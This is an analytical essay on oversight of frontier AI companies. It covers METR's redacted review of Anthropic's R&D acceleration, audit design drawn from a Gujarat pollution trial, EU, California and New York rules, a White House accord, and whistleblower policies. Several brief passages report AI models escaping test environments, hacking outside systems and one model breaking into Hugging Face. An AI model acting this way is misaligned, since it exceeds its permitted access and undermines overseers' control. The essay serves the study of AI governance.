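METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on November 5, 2026. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report. The evaluators say they could share their main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers.

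METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and to say whether they mattered to its findings. It used that right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers know roughly what is missing, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, but they can't check how METR weighed it.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Brinsa reports that he defended them by saying the missing details had commercial value and might help rival labs speed up. This argument is serious, since helping competitors accelerate could itself be dangerous. But the company could make it about almost any evidence of rapid progress, and in this case the company alone decided when it applied.

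#### The August risk report

METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. According to Brinsa, the public version said that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of the private indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

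The exact figure mattered because Anthropic's policy has an early warning threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Chan and Huamani quote METR's finding that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the threshold.

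The outside review was clearly useful here. A reader of the public report would have concluded that Anthropic was safely below a factor of two, while the company privately thought it might be above. This could happen even if every sentence in the report was true, so an auditor who checked only the truth of each sentence could have missed the discrepancy.

On November 10, Anthropic said in an amended investor filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, and said it was not relying on what it had observed from current ones. The policy allows this because the threshold applies whether the company observes the speed-up or only expects it.

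METR had published its findings five days earlier, but that doesn't mean it changed Anthropic's mind. Anthropic had the same data and may have been moving towards that conclusion for months. It was also about to sell shares to the public, which gave it legal reasons to disclose important facts about its business. Their private discussions could settle how much the review influenced Anthropic, but neither has published them.

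### Whether METR is independent enough

METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier ones, so it doesn't lose a fee when it criticises a company. It does use large amounts of free access to their models, as it discloses on its website. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the companies they assess.

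Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it is too small and too closely tied to Anthropic, and has no authority that the company can't revoke. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have to withdraw.

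During the autumn assessment, one member of METR's team had been in talks with Anthropic about a job, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. A waiting period like the one Brundage and colleagues propose would have been a better safeguard, because people can go easy on a possible employer without noticing.

Gyges is right that METR has no authority to stop a release. Bot Mutiny also reports a worry that criticising redactions could jeopardise future access to companies. METR can't do this kind of work without access, so the need to keep it may make a reviewer as cautious as a fee would.

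The claim that METR lacks any meaningful independence is harder to accept, because METR found fault with Anthropic's risk reports in both May and November. The November criticism came just before the company's stock market listing. That timing is weaker evidence of independence than it seems, because investors may well have liked hearing that Anthropic was improving its models twice as fast. But Anthropic can't have welcomed the finding that a public report had understated the acceleration.

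After its 2025 review, METR said that its practices at the time would not have been robust to a developer trying to game them. METR has since gained a lot of access, but Anthropic still supplies the evidence, so METR's work is best seen as a capable second opinion that depends on the company being honest.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to choose and pay auditors comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in India. Its environmental regulator required yearly audits of plants with a high potential to pollute, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) describes how Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and colleagues worked with the regulator to test an alternative at 473 plants over two years.

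The researchers picked 233 plants at random for the new system and left the other 240 under the old one. In the new system, they assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers checked some of the auditors' measurements by repeating them. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that about 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the engineers' measurements showed that about 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants they audited cut pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts.

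Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one. These firms evidently knew how to measure pollution but had lacked a reason to report it honestly, so more training would not have fixed the problem.

Duflo and colleagues changed how auditors were assigned, paid and checked all at once, so the trial's main result doesn't show how much each change contributed. An AI company that copied only the central fund might get much less of the benefit.

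The Gujarat plants also had a regulator that could punish them once it saw honest readings. An engineer could check a reading by measuring the same chimney again, whereas two honest experts can disagree about whether a model would really help someone make a weapon. This makes AI audits harder to check and easier to bias, since an auditor who wants to please a company can choose the more reassuring of two defensible conclusions without falsifying anything.

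METR charges no fee and has a public reputation to protect, so it is not much like the old Gujarat auditors. Commercial auditors resemble them more. Anthropic is also working with Accenture, a large consulting firm that is its business partner. Accenture's evaluators may be scrupulous, but the firm could lose much more than one audit fee if it quarreled with Anthropic.

The three changes could be adapted for AI audits. With few leading developers and few qualified auditors, a lottery might assign a cybersecurity expert to judge a biology test. An independent body could instead assign auditors from a qualified pool, as long as the companies had no say in the choice. The companies could pay into a common fund according to their size. A second team could repeat part of each audit with the same access and publish how often it reached a different conclusion.

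### Secrets, security, cost and a shortage of auditors

Some company secrets would help attackers or speed up rivals if they got out. This justifies limiting what companies publish much more than limiting what auditors see. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, and only the researchers directly involved learn about an unreleased model, which they refer to by a codename. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to a few auditors on the company's premises, and note that companies already share secrets with financial auditors and potential buyers.

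Secrecy creates another problem, even if every auditor is trustworthy. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that talk of verifying and auditing is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control. Cotra, who works at METR but wrote the paper in a personal capacity, argues that the field can't develop standards if it has to rely on opaque judgement.

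This is a strong objection to treating a favourable audit as proof that a company is safe, but a weaker one to starting audits now. An auditor can already establish whether a company ran its tests, withheld results or told the public something different from what it said internally. Auditors will also learn from this work which measures are useful, if companies let them publish enough for others to build on.

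Every additional organisation with access is another target for thieves. METR (2026) reported in August that attackers stole a key for using public models in March and tried in May to reach internal data through a part of its system it had accidentally exposed. It believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near misses and increased its spending on security. Working on the company's own equipment, as METR's staff did at Anthropic, should remove much of this risk because the data doesn't have to leave the company. But it also lets the company watch what the auditors look at, which could discourage employees from talking to them.

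Cost is the least convincing objection to auditing the richest developers. The review at Anthropic took two and a half people eleven weeks, or about half a year of one person's work, plus the time staff spent answering questions. A level 2 audit of the whole company would cost many times more, but still a small fraction of the cost of training a frontier model. Delay could cost more than the fees. Auditors can reduce delay by examining things that change slowly, such as security and decision-making, between releases, leaving only the new test results to check before a launch.

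The shortage of qualified people is the hardest problem to solve with money. METR lists about 25 technical staff, and it sent six of them, about a quarter, to Anthropic. It raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it can afford to grow, but it has to hire from the same small pool as the companies it assesses, which can usually pay more.

Companies that rush to hire auditors could end up with firms that know how to audit but can't tell a strong biology test from a weak one. Brundage and colleagues propose letting auditors form consortia or subcontract specialist work, and accrediting them by specialty. A general audit firm could then examine the records while biologists judged the test evidence. Until there are enough specialists, auditors should state which of a company's claims they were not competent to check.

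## What laws and agreements require

Outside reviewers have worked at Anthropic and OpenAI on terms the companies were free to refuse. A law can make such review mandatory, and can also require a company to appoint a risk officer or create a board committee. Three laws now deal with oversight at frontier AI companies: the EU's AI Act with its Code of Practice, California's Senate Bill 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Six companies also signed a voluntary accord with President Donald Trump in September 2026. Of these, only the EU's rules clearly let a regulator decide that a company's own safety standards are too low.

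### The EU Code of Practice

The AI Act covers any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever the company is based. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Developers of such models must test them, protect them against theft, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. The Act leaves most of the detail to a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. A company that follows the Code can use that to show that it complies with the Act, while other companies must show it in another way.

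The Code's Safety and Security chapter divides responsibility for risk into four parts, which closely match the Three Lines Model:

- **Ownership** belongs to the executives who run research and products, and to the managers under them.
- **Support and monitoring** belongs to at least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, who must not also run research or products.
- **Assurance** belongs to someone like a head of internal audit, who tells the board or another independent body whether the company's risk management is adequate.
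- **Oversight** belongs to a committee of the board or another suitable independent body.

The rule about the second executive is stricter than anything in the American laws and agreements. In 2024, Anthropic's chief science officer was also its Responsible Scaling Officer, which would have met the rule only if another executive did the monitoring.

However, this division is a safe harbour, meaning that a company using it is presumed to comply with the Code. Companies can allocate the work differently if that suits their structure, and the Code provides for a role for internal and external auditors only "if available". It also gives neither the risk officer nor the board committee a veto. Signatories promise to go ahead with a model only if its risks are acceptable, but they judge this themselves.

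For the model with the ambiguous biology results, a signatory would normally need qualified outside evaluators as well as its own tests. It could do without them if the model were at least as safe as a comparable one already assessed, or if it had searched early and found nobody qualified. The Code's example of such a search is a public call that stays open for 20 business days. Qualified evaluators are so few that companies could use the second exception often, although they must then allow for the extra uncertainty when they judge the risk.

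The outside evaluators must have expertise in the subject and in testing models, and the company may not store or analyse their test runs without permission. But they test a model and do not audit the company, so the Code guarantees little more than the lowest of the four AI Assurance Levels.

The company sends its framework and a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these rules. The public receives only summaries, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

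By August 2025, the Code's signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act, but it still has to obey the Act.

The Commission's enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model directly or through experts it appoints, and require a company to restrict or withdraw a model. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

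Because the Act itself requires companies to assess and reduce systemic risk, the Commission can find a company's framework inadequate even if the company followed it fully. To use that power well, the Commission will need staff with the expertise to challenge frontier companies on technical questions, such as how to test a model for biological risks.

### California's Senate Bill 53

SB 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026. Its main duties apply to large frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

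Such a company must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover, among other subjects, risk thresholds, safeguards, the security of model weights, the use of outside assessors and the risks of using models internally. It must also describe how the company reviews its risk assessments before it deploys a model, and the internal governance practices that make sure staff carry all this out. The law doesn't specify those practices, so a company could describe an independent risk committee or a monthly meeting of the people who built the model.

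When the company releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessment, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. It can remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why. If it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from internal use of its models, and it normally has 15 days to report a critical safety incident.

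The whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish these employees for telling the authorities, or a manager with power to investigate, that the developer has broken this law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must send monthly updates to the person who raised a concern, and report concerns and their responses to officers and directors every quarter. A concern that accuses an officer or director must not be reported to that person.

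This quarterly report is the only information that SB 53 specifically requires a company to give its directors. It could have helped OpenAI's board in 2023. However, an engineer outside the safety teams would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law for protection.

Only the state's attorney general can enforce the main duties, with civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. If the company in the biology example honestly decided that its model was below the threshold, the attorney general would struggle to punish it for being wrong.

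### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it to resemble California's law.

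The amended act dropped the ban and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. Like SB 53, it requires large developers to publish a framework but does not require any particular oversight body inside the company. Developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. The attorney general can sue developers that fail to report or make false statements.

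New York's main addition is a permanent office in its Department of Financial Services that will assess large developers and publish yearly reports. The department already supervises banks and insurers, so its staff know how to question a company's risk management, but they are less likely to be able to do the same for a model evaluation. The reports could put pressure on companies with weak oversight, even where the office can't order changes.

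### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia signed too, along with OpenAI's president and Elon Musk for xAI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

The accord sets out four layers of controls and audits. Most of its text appears in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). Each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including whether they hack into other systems. An internal team is to check that these controls work and that staff fix any problems. An independent outside auditor or evaluator is to assess the same controls. An independent board committee is to receive reports from the other three layers and make sure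 that the company acts.

The clause about hacking reflects recent events. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed cases in which models went beyond their test environments. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), The New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The accord tells companies to "empower" an internal team but doesn't specify what that team can do when executives ignore it.

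The accord creates no new legal duties, though Trump called it "morally binding". He told reporters that about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). A task force called the Super Intelligence Force now does this under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. In October it told AI companies to report incidents and warned that failure to take responsibility "will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

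#### The December deadlines

The original text had no deadlines, but the White House published some on December 3, after the task force had met with the six companies (SpaceX now represents xAI). By December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical safety controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027.

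The commitment about boards is weaker. Each company "will aim to have" an independent board committee meet by January 31 to review its compliance, according to the wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. On December 6, Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges were still voluntary and that no date had been set for the auditors to finish.

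The order of these dates is awkward because a company can hire its auditor a month before it has minimum standards to audit against. Its board committee can then meet before the auditor has any findings, in which case it will have to review compliance using mainly what management provides. This may just be how a new programme starts, and the first meeting would still be useful if the directors used it to set the scope of the audit and demand direct access to the results.

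#### What the accord leaves open

The accord sets no penalty for a company that misses a deadline. It doesn't require anyone to publish an audit or a summary of one. It also lets the company decide how qualified and independent the auditor must be and how much access the auditor gets. The published terms don't clearly prohibit a company from hiring a firm that helped design its safeguards, asking for a short review of one of them and keeping the report secret.

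Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, makes a similar complaint and wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts of interest and independent checks on audit quality. Desai runs a company that sells AI audits, so stricter rules could bring it business. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), also by an auditor, adds that a credible market would protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. Self-interest doesn't make either argument wrong, and in Gujarat, new rules led pollution auditors to report far more honestly.

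The accord will change some companies more than others. OpenAI and Anthropic already have board safety committees and regular outside reviewers, so they could comply without changing much. In July, the Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, so forming one would be a real improvement.

State law may also make some of these promises enforceable. If a company writes its accord commitments into its safety framework, SB 53 requires it to keep them. Even if the framework omits them, a false public claim that an independent auditor had approved the company's safeguards against catastrophic risk could break California's rule on misleading statements. A company therefore takes the least legal risk by leaving the accord out of its framework and describing the audit in modest terms.

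### The four instruments compared

The table applies the four criteria for oversight to what each instrument requires.

| Instrument | Independence | Access to information | Authority | Competence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Risk executive separate from research and products, under the safe harbour; board committee or similar body | Evaluators get access to models; AI Office gets frameworks and model reports | No internal veto; the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model | Outside evaluators need expertise in the subject and in testing |
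| SB 53 | No independent reviewer required | Directors get whistleblower reports every quarter; the state gets incident reports and risk summaries | No internal veto; the attorney general can seek fines | Not specified |
| RAISE Act (from January 2027) | No independent reviewer required inside the company; a state office assesses developers | The state gets incident reports within 72 hours | No internal veto; the attorney general can seek fines | Not specified for companies |
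| White House accord | Auditor and board committee must be "independent", without a definition | The committee gets reports from internal teams and auditors; the auditor's access is not specified | The committee must see that problems are fixed; no stated power to stop a release | Not specified |

The accord, which has no legal force, calls for more oversight bodies than either state law. The state laws are enforceable but let each company design its own oversight. None of the four requires that someone independent inside the company be able to stop a release, although ordinary company law already lets a board stop one.

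### When the law enforces a company's own promises

Under SB 53, a company that promises more in its safety framework has more ways to break the law. Suppose one company's framework says that an outside laboratory will repeat every biology test before a release, but the company skips this step for two of its four releases in a year. If each omission counts as one violation, the company could owe up to $2 million. A second company that promises to "consider external input where appropriate" and never consults anyone would owe nothing, although its models have had less scrutiny.

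Several existing promises depend on the company's own judgement. OpenAI and Meta, for example, decide for themselves when to consult outsiders. To prove that a company broke such a promise, an attorney general would have to show that it hadn't exercised its judgement at all, or had lied about it, which is much harder than showing that it missed a test.

The fines probably aren't large enough to explain much of this caution. Two million dollars is 0.4% of the revenue of the smallest company that the main duties cover, and a far smaller share of the largest company's revenue. Bad publicity and shareholder lawsuits over the Delaware duty of oversight probably matter more. SaferAI's low scores date from 2025, before SB 53 took effect, so it would be wrong to blame the law for all the gaps in the frameworks.

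The law also requires a company's framework to cover governance and internal use, and the company must explain publicly why it weakened a commitment. The Future of Life Institute found some of the 2026 frameworks fuller than their predecessors, which may be partly due to these rules. But a fuller framework can still contain few commitments that anyone could show the company had broken.

There is a good case for leaving companies some freedom. If a law had required Anthropic's quick biology tests, staff would have had to keep running them after they stopped being informative. Detailed rules could also entrench a bad method, or force a small developer to copy the committees of a much larger company. Even the simple computing thresholds may become outdated as developers learn to train dangerous models with fewer operations. California has provided for this by having its Department of Technology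 recommend updates to the definitions every year.

These arguments apply much more strongly to tests than to oversight. Nobody knows which biology test will be best in 2028, but it is already clear that the person who challenges a release shouldn't also be in charge of the product. A law could specify who must review a decision, what they may see and whether they can delay it, and leave the choice of tests to guidance that is easier to revise. The EU Code comes closest to doing this, although its safe harbour leaves companies room to argue for something weaker.

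### Proposals for binding federal rules

The US federal government has so far preferred agreements to laws. At the signing of the accord, the vice president praised the administration for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). An executive order in June had already offered national security agencies early access to the models most capable of cyberattacks. That arrangement is also voluntary and gives the government no authority to block a launch (Tech Times, 2026, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*).

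The accord's signatories accept that it may eventually make sense to turn the four layers into law. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start". His November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing at frontier companies and place evaluators inside them. The government could block risky training, and a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

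His plan would fill the largest gap in the American laws and agreements by letting an outsider stop a dangerous project before it caused harm. The 90-day waiting period would also be just long enough for a review like METR's assessment of Anthropic, which took eleven weeks. But the government would need its own technical staff. Otherwise, it would have to rely on the company's account when deciding whether to block training.

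An older bill, introduced by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal in September 2025, would require developers of advanced AI to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before deployment. The penalty for deploying a model in breach of this requirement would be at least $1 million a day, which would deter a large company more than a single $1 million fine. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it.

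A federal law could also reduce oversight if it replaced stronger state rules with weaker national ones. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws and told his advisers to prepare a national framework that would override many of them. Companies can fairly object to following several different sets of rules, but that objection is weaker here because SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act are now similar.

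Many of the current proposals include outside assessment. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) covers state and federal bills, executive actions and industry plans. In *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), the same organisation warns that a badly designed system could do more to protect AI companies than people. For instance, a company might use a favourable but narrow audit to defend itself in court against someone its model had harmed.

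David Sacks, a Trump adviser on AI, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* in December. The term means that an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it, often to keep out competitors. The worry is reasonable because Anthropic can afford embedded evaluators far more easily than a start-up can. Desai also warns that expensive audits could shut out smaller developers.

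It is less clear that this plan would work that way. Its burdens would fall on frontier companies, including Anthropic, and a compulsory wait would hurt the company with the strongest model most. Much would depend on where Congress set the threshold. A revenue threshold like California's $500 million would exempt most start-ups, but also a small company that had trained a dangerous model.

The charge of capture applies at least as well to the accord. Its six signatories agreed to meet regularly to write the safety standards, and each picks its own auditor. Sacks welcomed the accord in September, saying the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety.

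## What internal oversight should contain

The law leaves most of the design to companies, so a company that wants good oversight has to write its own rules. Independence, information, authority and competence are enough to judge whether an arrangement counts as oversight, but they are too general to put in a policy. The table below turns them into ten elements, each with a clause that a company could adopt. "The panel" means the group that reviews safety decisions, which could be a board risk committee with its own staff or a separate body that the board appoints.

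| Element | Failure it prevents | Sample clause |
|---|---|---|
| A mandate naming the decisions covered | Staff treat a risky choice as routine, so nobody reviews it | "The panel reviews every decision to train, use internally or release a model listed in Annex A, or to loosen its safeguards, and every change to this policy." |
| Direct access to test results and staff | Reviewers see only the decision-makers' summary | "The panel may read any test record and interview any employee without a manager's permission or presence." |
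| Power to stop or escalate | Executives hear an objection and go ahead anyway | "No release goes ahead while the panel objects. Only the full board may lift an objection, by a recorded vote." |
| Separation from those rewarded for release | Reviewers lose money or their jobs by objecting | "The board appoints and removes panel members and sets their pay. No member develops or sells models, or earns a bonus for a launch." |
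| Expertise and budget | Reviewers can't recognise weak evidence | "The panel has its own technical staff and may hire outside experts without management's approval." |
| Fixed triggers and review time | The review starts too late to change anything | "A test score within 10% of a threshold starts a review. The panel has 15 working days from the day it receives the complete evidence." |
| A written record that includes dissent | Doubts disappear before they reach the board | "The record states each unresolved objection in the objector's own words. The decision-maker answers each one in writing." |
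| Follow-up of findings | The company accepts a finding and never fixes the problem | "Each finding has a named owner and a deadline. The panel closes it only after seeing evidence of the fix." |
| A protected reporting channel | An employee who knows of a problem keeps quiet | "Anyone may report a safety concern anonymously to a director who holds no executive post. No agreement may forbid or penalise this." |
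| A regular outside check | The panel becomes weak or compliant, and nobody inside notices | "Every year, an auditor with no financial interest in the company tests whether these rules work and publishes its conclusions without needing approval." |

The numbers in the clauses are only starting points, but some other details matter a lot. The mandate has to cover internal use, for example. A panel that reviewed only releases would have had no reason to look at the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face, because OpenAI hadn't released it. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute asked OpenAI to evaluate the risks of internal use before staff start using a model widely. The mandate also covers changes to the policy, since executives could otherwise avoid an objection by rewriting the rule behind it.

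Separation is the hardest element to achieve fully. Many employees of AI companies own shares, so they gain from a successful launch even without a bonus. A company could pay panel members a fixed cash fee and recruit most of them from outside. It would be much harder to find technical staff willing to give up shares that might make them rich, so the panel may have to accept some members who own a few shares.

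Anthropic already does part of what the clause on dissent calls for. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive each risk report and the internal feedback on it. The company also promises to show the unredacted report to at least 200 employees. This makes it harder to leave out an awkward result, because someone who ran the test will probably notice. However, the directors usually get the feedback only after management has approved the report.

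The clause on outside checks goes beyond anything SaferAI found in 2025, when all twelve companies scored zero on promising not to interfere with outsiders' findings. Anthropic has since come closer. In a full external review, it lets reviewers publish anything that isn't confidential, including complaints about how the company treated them. It also rules out reviewers who have a financial interest in Anthropic, or who are related to, dating or living with anyone who works there. What reviewers can publish still depends largely on what the company calls confidential, as METR's heavily redacted assessment showed.

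### How much support experts give these measures

The best evidence of what specialists think dates from the spring of 2023. In *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) asked people from AI companies, universities and civil society about 50 practices that leading AI companies might adopt. Of the 92 experts they invited, 51 replied (55%), about half of whom worked at AI companies. Some questions were optional, so fewer people answered them.

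| Practice | Agreed somewhat or strongly | Agreed strongly | People who answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audits of models before release | 98% | 84% | 51 |
| Publishing the results of outside scrutiny | 89% | 50% | 38 |
| Outside audits of the company's governance | 86% | 46% | 37 |
| An internal audit team that reports to the board | 86% | 51% | 51 |
| At least two people making each critical decision | 84% | 53% | 38 |
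| A board risk committee | 81% | 54% | 37 |
| A chief risk officer | 79% | 50% | 38 |

Most of those who did not support having a board risk committee or a chief risk officer were neutral or said they didn't know. Only two of the 37 people asked about the committee opposed it, and one of the 38 asked about the risk officer opposed that. At the time, Schuett and colleagues found no public evidence that any leading AI company had either of these or an internal audit team.

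The high agreement is weaker support than it looks. Schuett and colleagues suspect that their abstract wording raised it, and two people who want a board risk committee can disagree about whether it should be able to stop a release. The survey didn't cover reviewers' access to staff, their budget or time, how a company should record dissent, or whistleblowers, which one respondent suggested adding. It therefore supports some of the ten elements in a general form and doesn't test the others.

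The sample also leaned heavily towards people already known for work on AI safety and governance, and Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that they probably favoured experts they knew. Product managers might have been less keen, and so might people who have sat on risk committees in banks or airlines and seen how little some of those committees do.

No newer survey seems to have asked the same questions. There are signs that support for outside checks has lasted. Brundage and colleagues, who wrote a 2026 proposal for audits, come from more than two dozen organisations, including universities, think tanks and AI testers. But people who help write such a proposal are not a random sample of experts.

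### The reporting channel

A panel with full access still has to know which of several thousand test records to ask for, and a tip from the person who ran the test may be the quickest way to find out. That person will only speak up if they trust the company not to punish them, and OpenAI's treatment of departing staff before 2024 gave people in the industry good reason for doubt.

#### OpenAI's old terms and what replaced them

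In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper described an agreement that OpenAI gave to departing employees. It barred them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives and from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the agreement could lose all the shares they had already earned. Willison quotes Piper as saying these were likely worth millions of dollars.

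OpenAI backed down within days. NBC Los Angeles reported that the company told former employees it had never cancelled anyone's earned shares and would not do so, and that it was "incredibly sorry that we're only changing this language now". According to Quartz, it also promised to drop non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and to release former staff from existing clauses unless they bound both sides. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that it had released a majority of past employees.

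The threat could have worked even if OpenAI never carried it out. Someone with millions of dollars at stake has little reason to test whether a company will do what it wrote, and the secrecy made it hard for former colleagues to compare their terms.

About two weeks later, current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, often called "Right to Warn". According to TechRepublic, the letter demanded that companies stop enforcing agreements against disparagement, create an anonymous route for raising concerns, support open criticism and end retaliation. Whistleblowers also complained that OpenAI's contracts discouraged staff from talking to federal regulators. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers* reports OpenAI's reply that its policy protected employees' right to make legally protected disclosures.

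OpenAI opened an anonymous hotline, the Integrity Line, in April 2024. Its compliance, legal, employee relations and security teams handle reports of possible violations and may pass some to the board's audit committee. AIWI, a group that campaigns for AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, says OpenAI became the first frontier company to do so that October. OpenAI now describes its process for AI safety concerns separately from its process for ordinary misconduct.

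OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute in 2026 that it still makes mutual non-disparagement agreements in specific cases, and that its confidentiality clauses could affect some public disclosures, though not reports to the company or to regulators. Both restrictions have sensible uses, since people on both sides of a dispute may want to end it quietly and a company has to protect trade secrets. But a senior researcher who leaves after a serious disagreement is probably among the most likely to be offered a mutual agreement, and may also know the most. Evidence that an unreleased model is dangerous will also often be a trade secret.

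Anthropic has a better rule. A non-disparagement clause in any agreement it offers can't prevent someone from raising safety concerns or revealing that the clause exists.

#### Anthropic's route past its risk officer

Anthropic's staff can send anonymous reports of possible breaches of its scaling policy to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to at least one executive who doesn't report to that officer. A complaint about the officer must go to at least one board member. Anthropic also promises to update the board every quarter on all reports, including those it could not substantiate. The unsubstantiated reports are useful because several about the same team may reveal a pattern.

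The route to the board may not be fully independent of management. According to AIWI, under the December 2025 version of the reporting policy, complaints about the officer went to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. She also sits on the board, so sending complaints to her would fulfill the promise to send them to a board member but keep them within management. The Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic 0 out of 10 on whether it has a separate channel for complaints about senior executives. The sample clause avoids the problem by requiring that complaints go to a director who holds no executive post.

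The published policy is also narrow, covering only breaches of the scaling policy. Other misconduct falls under a broader internal policy that Anthropic hasn't published. An employee who thinks a biology test followed every rule but was far too easy may not know which policy applies.

#### How the policies scored

In its Summer 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute rated whistleblowing policies on 29 criteria, scoring each from 0 to 10. It used public documents and companies' answers to a survey, and gave 0 where it had no information. The table shows the average score for each group of criteria.

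| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting channels and who can use them | 8 | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| Protection from retaliation | 7 | 7 | 8 | 6 |
| Investigations | 3 | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| Checks on whether the system works | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Protections specific to AI safety | 10 | 6 | 9 | 8 |
| Overall | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 4.7 |

xAI scored 1.0 overall. Among these five companies, only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a dedicated policy. Drew, in *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy*, thought that OpenAI's latest update could put pressure on others to follow.

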